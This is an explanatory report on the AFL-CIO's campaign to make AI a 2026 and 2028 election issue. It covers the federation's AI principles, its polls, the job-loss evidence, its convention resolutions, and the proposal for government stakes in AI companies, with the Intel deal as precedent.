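# The AFL-CIO, AI in the 2026 elections, and the proposal for government stakes in AI companies

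## What the AFL-CIO is and why AI became its concern

The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. In June 2026, at the end of its convention in Minneapolis, its president, Liz Shuler, told Eleanor Mueller of the news site Semafor that the federation would make artificial intelligence "a key driver" in the November 2026 midterm elections and the 2028 presidential race. She was also skeptical of a proposal, backed in different forms by Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, that AI companies give some of their shares to the federal government. But she did not reject it, saying the federation had taken no position when Trump tried this in other industries.

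### The federation and its member unions

The AFL-CIO is a federation of unions. Workers normally join one of its member unions, such as those for electricians, nurses or painters, and that union pays dues to the federation according to its size. Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*, counted 65 member unions with 15 million workers; the AFL-CIO's *2025 Year-End Report* (2025) gives "nearly 15 million." The federation was formed in 1955, when the American Federation of Labor merged with the Congress of Industrial Organizations. Unions represent barely 10% of the US workforce (Gonyea, 2026, *Union organizing, midterms take center stage at AFL-CIO convention in Minneapolis*), so the federation starts any election campaign from a minority position.

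The member unions, or affiliates, run their own affairs. Under the federation's constitution, they are "not subordinate to, or subject to the general direction and control of" the AFL-CIO. This wording comes from a book of amendments for the 2001 convention that the AFL-CIO (2017) posted online. In practice, each affiliate sets its own policy on AI and negotiates its own contracts. If a hospital chain buys software that decides how many nurses a ward needs, the nurses' union bargains over it without the AFL-CIO taking part.

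An affiliate that dislikes a federation policy can ignore it or leave. The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union, decided to leave after 61 years, according to the *About Us* page of the federation's South Carolina branch, SC AFL-CIO. Apart from suspending a union that stops paying dues, the federation's heaviest sanction is expulsion, which requires a two-thirds roll-call vote of the convention under the 2001 text. In a roll call, affiliates' delegates cast one vote for each member they represent, so a few big unions can block almost anything they dislike.

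This leaves the AFL-CIO with the work that unions find easier to do together. It endorses candidates, lobbies Congress and the state legislatures, sends out canvassers, and coordinates campaigns that its affiliates would otherwise run separately. In 2025 its lawyers, with affiliates and allies, also filed or assisted on dozens of lawsuits against the Trump administration, including litigation to restore the bargaining rights of 1 million federal workers. The federation can also make agreements with companies that are looser than labor contracts. Since December 2023 it has had a partnership with Microsoft, which Shuler told Brady covers training and policies for responsible AI.

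### How it reaches voters

Nearly 500 state and local labor councils do most of the political work. Each state has its own federation, and below it are councils that cover a city or a group of counties. These bodies are made up of delegates from the affiliated unions' local branches.

The AFL-CIO can give orders to its state federations and local councils, but not to the unions whose members staff them. The AFL-CIO (2022) rules for state federations require them to follow its policy on national affairs. The AFL-CIO (2022) rules for local councils impose the same duty and allow the national president to suspend a council's officers or revoke its charter. A labor council in Ohio, for example, may not campaign against national AFL-CIO policy on AI, but an electricians' local that sends delegates to that council may do so if its own national union allows it.

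The local councils' job is to register union members and their families to vote, explain the issues, get them to the polls, and press for or against legislation. The councils may not take part in collective bargaining or order a strike, and they can help in a labor dispute only if the national union involved asks or consents.

Different levels of the AFL-CIO decide endorsements for different offices. A local council decides on candidates for city, county and school board offices. For the state legislature and the US House, it can only make recommendations to the state federation, which has the final word on those races and on governors and US senators. The national AFL-CIO decides on the presidency, and state federations and local councils must support its choice. A local council needs two-thirds of the votes cast to support or oppose a candidate; otherwise it stays neutral. It can also give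 a "limited endorsement" to a candidate who has a weak record on labor's issues but still looks better than the opponent.

The two-thirds rule matters more for AI than for most subjects because unions disagree about data centers, the large computing centers that run AI. The construction unions, known as the building trades, want to build them. If these unions hold more than a third of the votes in a council, they can block its endorsement of a county candidate who promises to keep data centers out. Unions that oppose data centers can, with the same share of votes, block the endorsement of a candidate who welcomes them.

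Shuler told Gonyea that the federation would reach voters through social media, targeted messages and one-on-one conversations between members. She told Mueller that between elections the councils would also steer members toward their state legislatures, because little was happening on AI at the federal level.

### What it means to own a stake

The proposal that Shuler doubted involves an equity stake, which is ownership of part of a company through its shares. For example, a company might be worth $100,000, with its founders owning all 900 of its shares. If it issues 100 new shares and gives them to the government, there are 1,000 shares worth $100 each, and the government owns a tenth of the company, or $10,000. The company has received no new money, so the founders' holding falls from $100,000 to $90,000.

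If the directors then pay out $2,000 of the year's profit as a dividend, each share earns $2 and the government collects $200. The money goes to the Treasury or public fund that holds the shares, and households receive some of it only if a separate law distributes it. The directors may also pay no dividend, as fast-growing companies often do because they prefer to spend the profit on expansion. The government can then make money only by selling shares that have gained value.

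The government's share of the votes could differ from its share of the company. Ordinary shares usually carry one vote each on questions such as who sits on the board, which would give the government 100 votes out of 1,000. But the company could instead give it nonvoting shares with the same $200 dividend. Or the founders could hold special shares with ten votes each, as is common at technology companies, and the government would then have about 1% of the votes despite owning a tenth of the company.

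If the share price falls from $100 to $60, the government's stake falls from $10,000 to $6,000. The government owes nobody the difference and is still entitled to a tenth of any dividend, but a public fund that had counted on $10,000 is $4,000 short. If the company fails, its lenders collect first and the shares may be worth nothing.

Far more money is involved at the largest AI companies. In June 2026 Google held about 14% of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Brady put that stake at around $135 billion, based on a company valuation of $965 billion. If the valuation halved, Google would lose about $67 billion on paper.

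### Why unions worry about AI

The unions' worries about AI began with pay and working conditions rather than with the claim on AI profits that shares would give the public. In August 2023, while Hollywood's screenwriters and actors were on strike, Shuler called on the labor movement to lead the effort against job losses to AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023). She feared that AI would make people "earn less" and make their jobs worse, and she wanted workers to share in the wealth it created.

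By April 2026 her language was stronger. At an event described in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, she called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime," though she also called the movement "anti-greed" and denied that it was anti-technology. Her examples concerned treatment on the job more than layoffs. One was systems that track workers' movements and penalize "time off task." Another, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*, was a worker who, by her account, reported feeling ill, was told by an AI system to keep working or risk dismissal, and died. At the Minneapolis convention, union leaders added concerns about "bossware" (software that monitors employees), digital replicas of performers, and the use of AI to turn skilled work into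 unskilled work, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

Employment statistics miss nearly all of this. A warehouse worker whose every pause goes on a computer's record still counts as one job.

### The evidence on jobs

There is more evidence on the number of jobs lost, and it is less dramatic than the speeches. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month.

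The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI has varied widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, also tracks announced job cuts. By its count, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October they cited it for 1,265, the lowest figure of the year.

Both counts depend on what companies choose to announce, so they can be too low or too high. They miss jobs lost when a firm stops hiring junior copywriters, for example, without laying anyone off. Goldman's own modeling, which goes beyond announced layoffs, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June, more than double the average from the layoff count. The counts also include companies that cite AI but may not have automated anything. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said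 in April that whether or not AI was replacing particular jobs, it was taking the money that had paid for them. Layoffs made to pay for computing power belong in the count, but they are poor evidence that software can do the work.

By contrast, Dong and Briggs estimate that employment in the kinds of construction exposed to data centers has run 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, up from an estimate of 212,000 that Fortune reported in June. The gains go to electrical contractors, heating and cooling installers, and similar trades, but they may not last. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, an industry-backed advocacy group, of roughly 4.7 million temporary construction jobs from the data center boom and 697,000 permanent jobs running the buildings. Those totals are so far above Goldman's that they must cover a broader set of jobs, but the ratio of about seven temporary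 jobs to each permanent one fits what other industry observers expect.

Subtracting 208,000 layoffs from 319,000 construction jobs does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the two figures measure different things. The layoff figure counts individual dismissals, while the construction figure is the gap between actual employment and an estimated trend. Neither tracks what happened to particular people afterward, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to have found work wiring data centers. The figures still help explain the politics inside the AFL-CIO, since the gains and losses fall on members of different unions. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports the same split, with some unions seeking protection while the building trades were already benefiting.

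Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 86,000, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The unemployment rate still fell, from 4.1% in October to 4.0%, because 178,000 people left the labor force and the official measure counts only those who have a job or are looking for one. The average spell of unemployment reached 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021. But a broader measure of unemployment, which includes discouraged workers and people stuck in part-time jobs, fell to 7.5%, its lowest since January 2025.

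Economists read the same report in opposite ways. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong," saying that almost everyone who wanted work had it. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw an economy stuck in a "low hire, low fire" state. Both readings can be explained without AI, and the national unemployment rate could hardly show AI's effect on jobs. Even if all 208,000 people in Goldman's count were still looking for work, they would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the rate in a labor force of roughly 170 million.

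Comparing industries gives better evidence of harm. Dong and Briggs find that industries where businesses have adopted AI more heavily have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. They see these effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and unemployment among young tech workers now exceeds the rate for tech workers overall. This is a correlation, and something else could be hurting the same industries. In August 2026, Goldman's analysts still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers." *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October Goldman described them in a memo as spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

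Briggs expects more to come. His October forecast, described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), rests partly on companies' past tendency to save automation layoffs for downturns. If that pattern holds, a low layoff count in a year without a recession is only weak reassurance. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Goldman's economists, in their outlook for 2027, expected slow hiring and few layoffs to continue through that year, with AI displacement having a larger effect afterward. On that timetable, job losses would begin to mount around the 2028 presidential race.

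## October 2025 to June 2026: how the AFL-CIO made AI an election issue

The AFL-CIO began its AI program a year before the midterms, and at first the elections had little to do with it. On October 15, 2025, the federation published eight principles for employers and legislators. The union leaders who introduced them criticized technology companies and the Trump administration but did not mention the coming vote. Shuler connected the program to the midterms in a speech in April 2026. In June the federation's convention adopted the principles as part of a resolution that also warned politicians.

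### The eight principles

The AFL-CIO launched the program as the Workers First Initiative on AI and later also called it the Workers First AI Agenda. The federation promised to educate and mobilize union members nationwide. It linked the principles to a task force of state federations, formed that summer to push for state and city AI laws and led by Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts and Lorena Gonzalez of California. The AFL-CIO stressed that the subject crossed party lines, noting that all 50 states had introduced AI measures and about 40 had passed some. Lynch was more partisan, accusing Trump and Vice President JD Vance of giving technology executives a "green light" to attack workers' rights.

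The principles fill the four pages of the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a workplace they would mean the following:

1. Stronger labor rights and wider collective bargaining. An employer would negotiate with its workers before bringing in a new system and, if the system cost jobs, provide advance notice, income support and retraining. It could not use software that alerts managers when someone says the word "union."
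2. Guardrails against harmful uses at work. If a monitoring system penalized a worker for taking a bathroom break or not smiling enough, the worker could appeal, and a human would have to review the decision. Employers would need workers' consent to collect data about them and would have to test systems before and during use.
3. Copyright and intellectual property. A company could not train a model on a musician's recordings without the musician's explicit consent and payment. Performers and athletes would have protection against the copying of their voices and likenesses.
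4. Worker-centered training. Workers whose jobs change because of AI would learn new skills through registered apprenticeships or programs that unions and employers run together, instead of low-quality courses that promise a quick fix.
5. Worker voice in research and development. A research team that takes public money to develop workplace AI would have to include workers and their unions from the beginning.
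6. Transparency and accountability. A company could not let a secret algorithm decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or fire. It would owe workers an explanation they could understand, and those in safety-sensitive jobs could override an AI decision without retaliation. Companies whose systems hurt people would face significant financial penalties.
7. Government purchasing. A public agency could not introduce an AI tool that affects its employees' work without first negotiating with their unions.
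8. Civil rights and democracy. An employer could not use a hiring system that excludes applicants because of their race, gender, age or disability. Anyone who used AI to undermine elections, with deepfakes for example, would face serious consequences.

The demand for consent may be the hardest for employers to meet. A warehouse that tracks every package scanner also tracks the person holding it, and the system would stop working if workers could refuse. But consent means little if workers can be fired for refusing. The federation explicitly called for protecting workers from retaliation when they appeal a decision, override one or report a misuse of AI, but not when they decline to hand over their data.

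The document contains no model contract clauses, bill numbers or fine amounts. A union with a contract can win much of what it lists through bargaining, and some already had. But most US workers have no union, and for them nearly all of it would require legislation. The principles therefore gave the federation a reason to care who sits in state legislatures and Congress, even before it said anything about the midterms.

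The eight principles also included no claim on the AI companies' profits or shares. The federation wrote that AI should benefit everyone, "not just tech billionaires and corporate shareholders," but its demands mostly concerned how employers bring AI into the workplace, and would give workers more control over the software there. The demands involving money were for payment for creative work, income support for people who lose their jobs, and penalties for harm.

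### From the March summit to the Press Club

On March 26, 2026, the federation and its Tech Institute, a policy body that Shuler created in 2021, held the Workers First AI Summit at a Washington hotel. Union leaders, lawmakers, academics and corporate representatives attended. Shuler told them she wanted "unconventional partnerships" and a big coalition, according to the federation's own account in WNYLaborToday's *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026). Two days earlier, technology executives, Trump administration officials and members of Congress had praised AI at an event across town that OpenAI, Google and other companies funded. Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) treated the two as rival events.

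At the summit, union leaders called on Congress and the states to pass AI guardrails while the Trump administration was trying to deregulate the industry, Weykamp (2026) reported in *Punching In*. Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, an AFL-CIO affiliate, said the same flawed AI that manages people at work also decides their credit scores and mortgage applications, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA President Claude Cummings Jr. Represents CWA at AFL-CIO AI Symposium*. This point was useful to a federation that needs voters outside its own membership, because most voters have a credit score but few have a union contract.

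Shuler spoke at the National Press Club a month later, on April 28. Some sources give the date as June, probably because she gave similar interviews around the convention, but the National Press Club's *Photos* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's report from the event confirm the April date. She repeated lines from the summit, including a promise that employers would not "fire us by app," and also talked about the elections. Ryan (2026) reported the same day, in *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*, that unions intended to make AI guardrails a key issue in the midterms and beyond, so the plan Shuler described to Mueller in June was at least six weeks old.

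She aimed it at both parties. "We don't care if you're Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump," she said, according to the National Press Club's account, naming California's Democratic governor and the Republican president. She saw a void on AI in both parties and said that legislation had great potential but that "no one has the will." Until that changed, unions would keep bargaining and, where necessary, striking for small gains.

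Some of her evidence was less precise than her demands. She cited a Goldman Sachs projection that AI could displace about 7% of US workers, which she calculated as 12 million people. Seven percent of the 163 million workers she mentioned is 11.4 million. The time period matters more than the rounding, and reports of it differ. Broadband Breakfast gave it as ten years, while another report quoted her as saying "the next few years." Over ten years, the projection averages a little over 1 million workers a year.

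Broadband Breakfast's story of the sick worker who died also differs from the Press Club's account, in which an algorithm refused to reassign an Amazon worker with back pain and, after the worker died, managers told colleagues to work around the body. These may be two cases or one case told differently. Neither account names the worker or gives a date, so the story is hard to check.

### One poll, announced twice

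Shuler used the speech to preview a poll that the AFL-CIO released on May 12, as Ryan (2026) reported in *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*. In both April and May, the federation said that 94% of respondents wanted to know if AI was monitoring workers, that 7% of those with jobs had heard this from their employer, and that this amounted to a "10-to-1 gap." Mueller was almost certainly referring to the May release when she asked Shuler in June about a "new poll" on workers' trust in unions.

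David Binder Research conducted the survey for the AFL-CIO in mid-April. The fullest description of its design is in *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, an article in People's World, a left-wing labor news site. The article reports a weighted sample of 1,164 registered voters, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. The sample includes an "oversample" of 364 union members, a group deliberately interviewed in larger numbers so that the pollster could report its answers separately. Weighting should reduce union members to their real share of voters in the overall results, since they would otherwise make up almost a third.

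Other accounts give different numbers. Shuler said the survey took four months and covered more than 1,200 workers, while Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives a sample of 1,588. The published margin of error fits a sample of 1,164 better than one of 1,588, because the usual formula, 98 divided by the square root of the sample size, gives 2.9 points for the smaller sample and 2.5 for the larger. The four months may cover the whole research effort, which also included focus groups and surveys by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization.

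The makeup of the poll's sample matters more than its size. In *New Polling*, the AFL-CIO called the respondents "working people" and "workers," but they were registered voters. That group includes retirees and people without jobs, and it leaves out workers who are not citizens or never registered. A sample of voters is right for an election campaign, but it is a weaker basis for statements about what US workers think.

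The best-known result is the 95% of people who, as Shuler described it, say AI should not be used for hiring, firing or setting pay. In the wording People's World quotes, pollsters asked about a proposal to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues affecting individual workers' employment. Someone could support that and still be happy for software to rank 500 job applications, as long as a manager chose whom to hire. The poll found almost universal support for giving humans the final say, which is a weaker demand than keeping AI out of these decisions.

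The "10-to-1 gap" is also less clear than it sounds. Among respondents with jobs, 7% said their employer had disclosed how or when AI was monitoring their work, and 70% said it had not. The 70% must include people whose employers have no AI monitoring to disclose. In April Shuler said that only about half of respondents reported that their employers were using AI at all. The figures do show that very few workers have heard anything from their employers about AI monitoring.

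Support was lower for proposals that would give unions more power. About 75% backed strengthening union contracts, the lowest figure for any protection in the poll, compared with 92% who wanted "guardrails against misuse of AI in the workplace" and 85% who wanted workers to have a say in how technology is designed.

### How a sponsor's wording can shape the answer

A poll's sponsor can get a high number without falsifying anything, by asking about a proposal that sounds good and leaving out its drawbacks. Hardly anyone favors "misuse," so people are likely to say yes to guardrails against it. If the question had mentioned that human review might slow down hiring or raise a company's costs, some of the 92% would probably have hesitated.

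The federation's own research comes close to testing this. Data for Progress also polled voters for the AFL-CIO on similar subjects, and the results reported in The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* were consistently lower.

| Subject | David Binder Research | Data for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Telling workers that AI is monitoring them | 94% | 85% |
| Human control | 95% want a human to make the final decision | 79% oppose using AI without meaningful human oversight |
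| Workers' say | 85%, on how technology is designed | 72%, on how AI is introduced at work |

The two polls had the same sponsor and covered broadly the same subjects, but their results differ by 9 to 16 points. Differences in sample and wording may explain the gap, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. The AFL-CIO's May release combined findings from both polls. Its statement that transparency, human oversight and worker voice all drew more than 72% agreement fits the Data for Progress results, while its 94% figure came from the Binder poll.

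Business groups can do the same in the other direction. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 National Survey on Unions* (2025), 78% agreed that 20 days is too short for workers "to get all the information they need" before voting on a union, and only 20% wanted to cap the campaign at 20 days. The Chamber included a reason, and an appealing one, only with the first option. A union would likely have found more support for the cap by writing that a longer campaign gives employers more time to pressure their staff. The survey covered 1,000 registered voters, a sample comparable to the AFL-CIO's.

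The AFL-CIO did not create the public's worry about AI, however, and the wording of its polls does not explain that worry away. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had no union sponsor, found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The AFL-CIO's polls are less reliable as a measure of how many people support each remedy.

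The results on trust need the same caution. The federation said that people "overwhelmingly" trust unions over either party to protect them from AI. In the Binder poll, 38% of voters gave unions a positive score on AI and 12% a negative one. Positive scores were 17% for the Democrats, 10% for the Republicans and 6% for employers. Unions did better than the other three combined, but most voters did not rate them positively. Among independents, whom campaigns most want to reach, 43% rated unions positively, and employers came second, ahead of both parties.

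A party looks much stronger in a poll when its only competition is the other party. In the fall of 2025, HarrisX and the nonprofit Merit America asked 3,048 lower-wage workers which party was doing better at preparing US workers for AI. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 40% chose the Democrats and 30% the Republicans, far above the parties' scores in the AFL-CIO's poll. The two polls asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of leaving unions out.

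An earlier AFL-CIO survey, also by Binder, asked about trust in a third way. In August 2025, it asked 2,473 workers whether they trusted each of several groups "quite a bit, some, just a little, or not at all." ATU, the transit workers' union, has slides of the results that count the first two answers as trust. On that measure, 51% of the workers who trusted neither party still trusted unions. This figure cannot be compared with the 38% to show that trust fell, because counting "some" as trust produces higher figures than asking who would protect workers best, and because the 51% concerns unions in general.

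These figures don't measure how many votes AI will move. A voter may want a human to decide who gets fired and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. And when nine in ten voters of both parties agree with a statement, candidates of both parties can agree with it too without losing support. For AI to decide votes, the AFL-CIO needed candidates to disagree about it.

### What the convention adopted

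The convention ran from June 7 to 10 in Minneapolis. Delegates re-elected Shuler without opposition and passed the AI text as part of Resolution 7, a long statement on jobs that also covers trade, shipbuilding and energy. They also wanted AI safeguards in public schools, human oversight of automated systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and assurances that AI would support the judgment of health care workers without replacing it. Six of the 19 resolutions described in North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* mention AI, though none deals with AI alone.

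The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* repeats the eight principles almost word for word. The federation's leaders had launched them as a program in October, and at the convention delegates from the affiliates voted for them. The resolution also includes a separate passage on data centers, a subject on which unions were harder to unite. To put the principles into practice, delegates approved a broad campaign with three objectives.

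Under the heading of guardrails, the federation wants worker-centered AI laws in every state, covering discrimination, privacy, data security, and health and safety. It also wants to bar government agencies from letting technology make decisions that determine people's rights and from using it as an excuse to eliminate positions. The first limit would stop a state from letting software decide on its own to cut off someone's unemployment benefits. The second protects jobs, and it could also prevent an agency from saving money when software makes some of its work unnecessary.

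The second objective is guarantees for people who lose work or whose jobs get worse. The federation would try to prevent this through bargaining, executive action and legislation, including the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of performers. Where prevention fails, it wants a stronger safety net, with government, employers and technology companies sharing responsibility. Delegates had past trade deals in mind, which they blamed for leaving workers and their towns to bear the losses. They did not say how large the new benefits should be or how to divide the cost. Employers and legislators would probably resist on those points.

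The third is growth and opportunity. Workers would take part at every stage of innovation, private and public employers would have to bargain over AI, and unions would expand their training programs. Here, in the sentence closest to the debate over government stakes, delegates also demanded "economic policies that allow workers to share in the economic gains that technology brings."

That demand went beyond the principles of October 2025. It had public support, at least as Data for Progress worded the question, with 78% of voters agreeing that workers should share in the profits AI creates. But the demand did not specify a method. Higher wages, profit-sharing at companies that use AI, or a tax on AI companies that pays for benefits would satisfy it. A public fund holding AI companies' shares could too, if the money reached workers. Another resolution called for a more definite way to move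 money, higher taxes on corporations and wealthy people, but it was not specifically about AI. As policy, the convention neither endorsed government stakes nor ruled them out.

The AI text ends with a warning that elected leaders can support the technology industry's drive for profit or stand with working people who want careful technological change, but "you can't do both." According to Axios, the resolution passed easily. To avoid making the event too political, the federation had not invited potential 2028 presidential candidates, but its leaders criticized some of them. Lynch called Newsom's recent executive order on AI "not helpful" because it ordered more research when unions wanted action.

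As written, the warning does not specify which votes in Congress or a state legislature would put a politician on the wrong side, or what the federation would do in response. Shuler was more specific in her convention speech. According to People's World's *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles* (2026), she told presidential hopefuls, naming Newsom and Trump, that those who did not support giving workers a say in AI would not get labor's backing in 2028. The threat was real for Newsom and other Democrats who hoped to run, but mostly symbolic for Trump, because the Constitution bars him from being elected president again.

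### The plan to turn out voters

At the convention, the federation set a turnout target of 16 million union members and their relatives for November, compared with 14 million in the 2022 midterms. Relatives account for a large part of the target, since the affiliates had only about 15 million members, some of whom cannot or do not vote. The Service Employees International Union, with two million members, had rejoined the federation in 2025 after two decades outside it. If the 2022 figure left out its members' households, the federation could achieve much of the increase by including them, without persuading anyone new to vote.

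To find those voters, the federation planned to start with 1,500 people in early July and ask each to recruit 15 more, to reach its target of 22,500 by July 3. People's World's *Unions to mobilize army of 22,500 election workers by July 3* (2026) reports a further goal of eight times that number, or 180,000 people, by Labor Day. Each of the 180,000 would have to bring about 11 additional voters to the polls to produce the extra 2 million, or about 89 each if there were only 22,500 recruits. Shuler also asked every state federation and local labor council to recruit 5% more. The federation did not immediately say how much it would spend on advertising.

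The 50,000 "election protectors" had a different job, which was to make sure that people who wanted to vote could do so. They were to be trained volunteers who would staff hotlines for reports of voter intimidation and go to polling places where Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents might appear. Their job did not include persuading voters about AI or any other issue.

The results of the 2024 election explain the emphasis on turnout. According to the slides from ATU, Republicans won their three closest House races by a combined 7,000 votes, and 26,000 union members and relatives in those districts did not vote. In the Senate races in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, the combined margin was 63,000 votes, and 493,000 people in union families did not vote. These comparisons make the strategy look a little better than it is, because nonvoters would not all have chosen the same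 party. To erase the 7,000-vote margin in the House races, all 26,000 would have had to vote and favor the Democrats by about 63% to 37%. The Senate races had a larger pool of nonvoters, so a much smaller preference would have been enough to erase the margin.

AI was one of several reasons the federation gave its members to vote, and it was not the main one at the session that approved the recruiting plan. Speakers there talked about Trump's dismissal of 317,000 federal workers, the cancellation of union contracts covering about a million more, cuts to health programs, and the redrawing of congressional districts to favor Republicans. People's World described the main electoral goal as taking Congress away from the Republicans. That goal fit poorly with Shuler's message on AI, which blamed both parties. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, objected to automatic support for the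 Democrats and urged unions to fund union members running for office.

The federation's AI plans were mostly for legislation. Resolution 7 provided for more AI policy training for the unions and labor councils that would lobby state legislatures. The turnout targets did not specify how many voters to contact about AI or which races to raise it in. A canvasser would count toward the 22,500 target whether they talked to voters about bathroom surveillance or Medicaid. Even if 16 million union voters turned out, the total would not show whether AI had motivated any of them to vote.

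Endorsements offered a more direct way to use AI in the election, but the condition delegates set for them in Resolution 5 was support for collective bargaining. That overlaps with the AI program, because the federation wants employers to bargain over new technology. But a candidate could meet the condition and still oppose every state bill on workplace AI.

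## Early 2025 to June 10, 2026: how the idea of a government stake in AI companies reached the White House

The delegates in Minneapolis wanted workers to share in the gains from AI but did not choose a method. More than a year earlier, in early 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, had suggested in a conversation with President Donald Trump that AI companies could give the government some of their shares, according to two anonymous sources in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*.

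A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had offered equity in OpenAI itself and imagined a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts. The Alaska fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children, with a $1,000 government contribution for those born from 2025 through 2028. A laid-off worker could spend an Alaska-style dividend immediately, but not money locked in an investment account. Congress created Trump Accounts in July 2025, so the comparison probably describes a later version of the pitch.

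Nothing public came of Altman's offer that year. But in August 2025 the Trump administration took a large stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Trump was still boasting about that deal when he took up the idea of stakes in AI companies in June 2026.

### How Intel's grants became shares

Before anyone asked Intel for shares, the government had pledged the company about $7.8 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States, and had paid $2.2 billion of it, Fortune (2025) reported. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted something in return for the rest. "We think America should get the benefit of the bargain," he said.

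On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to issue shares in exchange for two sums it had expected to receive as grants, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors.

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants not yet paid | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
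| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 (average) |

The deal closed on August 27, when Intel (2025) received the full $5.695 billion and issued the first block of shares to the Commerce Department. It put the second block into escrow, where a third party holds the shares until Intel receives the matching Secure Enclave payments. If some of those payments never arrive, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares, and Intel cancels the other half.

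Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for shares he valued at about $11 billion, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. Both descriptions are partly right, because the money came from the government, but Intel was already in line to receive it without giving up any shares. Intel's other shareholders bore the cost, since they now owned a smaller part of the company.

The government also gave up many of the conditions on Intel's CHIPS grants and, according to Intel, its rights to take back the $2.2 billion already paid or to share in profits connected with it. A letter to Lutnick on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2025) complained that the deal had no safeguards to ensure American workers and taxpayers benefited. That was slightly too strong, since Intel kept some obligations, including one on stock buybacks, and might have to repay money if it broke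 them. But none of the terms Intel described to investors dealt with jobs, wages or unions.

The stake is 9.9% of Intel and comes with no seat on the board. The government must vote its shares, almost always as Intel's directors recommend. Early coverage, including Fortune's, wrongly said it could not vote them. If dissatisfied shareholders nominated rival directors, nearly a tenth of the votes would automatically go against those candidates. The government may vote as it likes only on proposals that would break the agreement, keep Intel from carrying it out, or seriously damage the company's relationship with the US government. An administration that wanted more influence could try to read the last exception broadly.

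The government also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips, within five years. This makes it expensive for Intel to sell its factories. At the share price in early December 2026, the government would pay about $9.5 billion less than market value for those shares.

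### Whether Intel had a choice

After calling on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, Trump met him in the Oval Office on August 11, 2025. Later that month, according to Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." WIRED found the notes in court documents, and *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarized them. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as not "attractive to the company," but the directors approved the deal two days later.

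An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the board and the Commerce Department in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Paisner alleges the deal was illegal and an "extortionary" seizure. Intel's lawyers respond that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Lutnick has given a third account, in which Tan told him before the Oval Office meeting that he did not want the grant money. Calcalist noted that neither man had explained why. A federal judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

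Intel had warned investors in August 2025 that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorized or void. Many other deals could be open to similar challenges. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the lawsuit and counted about 30 government deals with companies. NOTUS counted at least 10 direct investments, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted roughly 20 companies, including those in which the government holds only warrants or special "golden" shares.

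### What the Intel stake is worth

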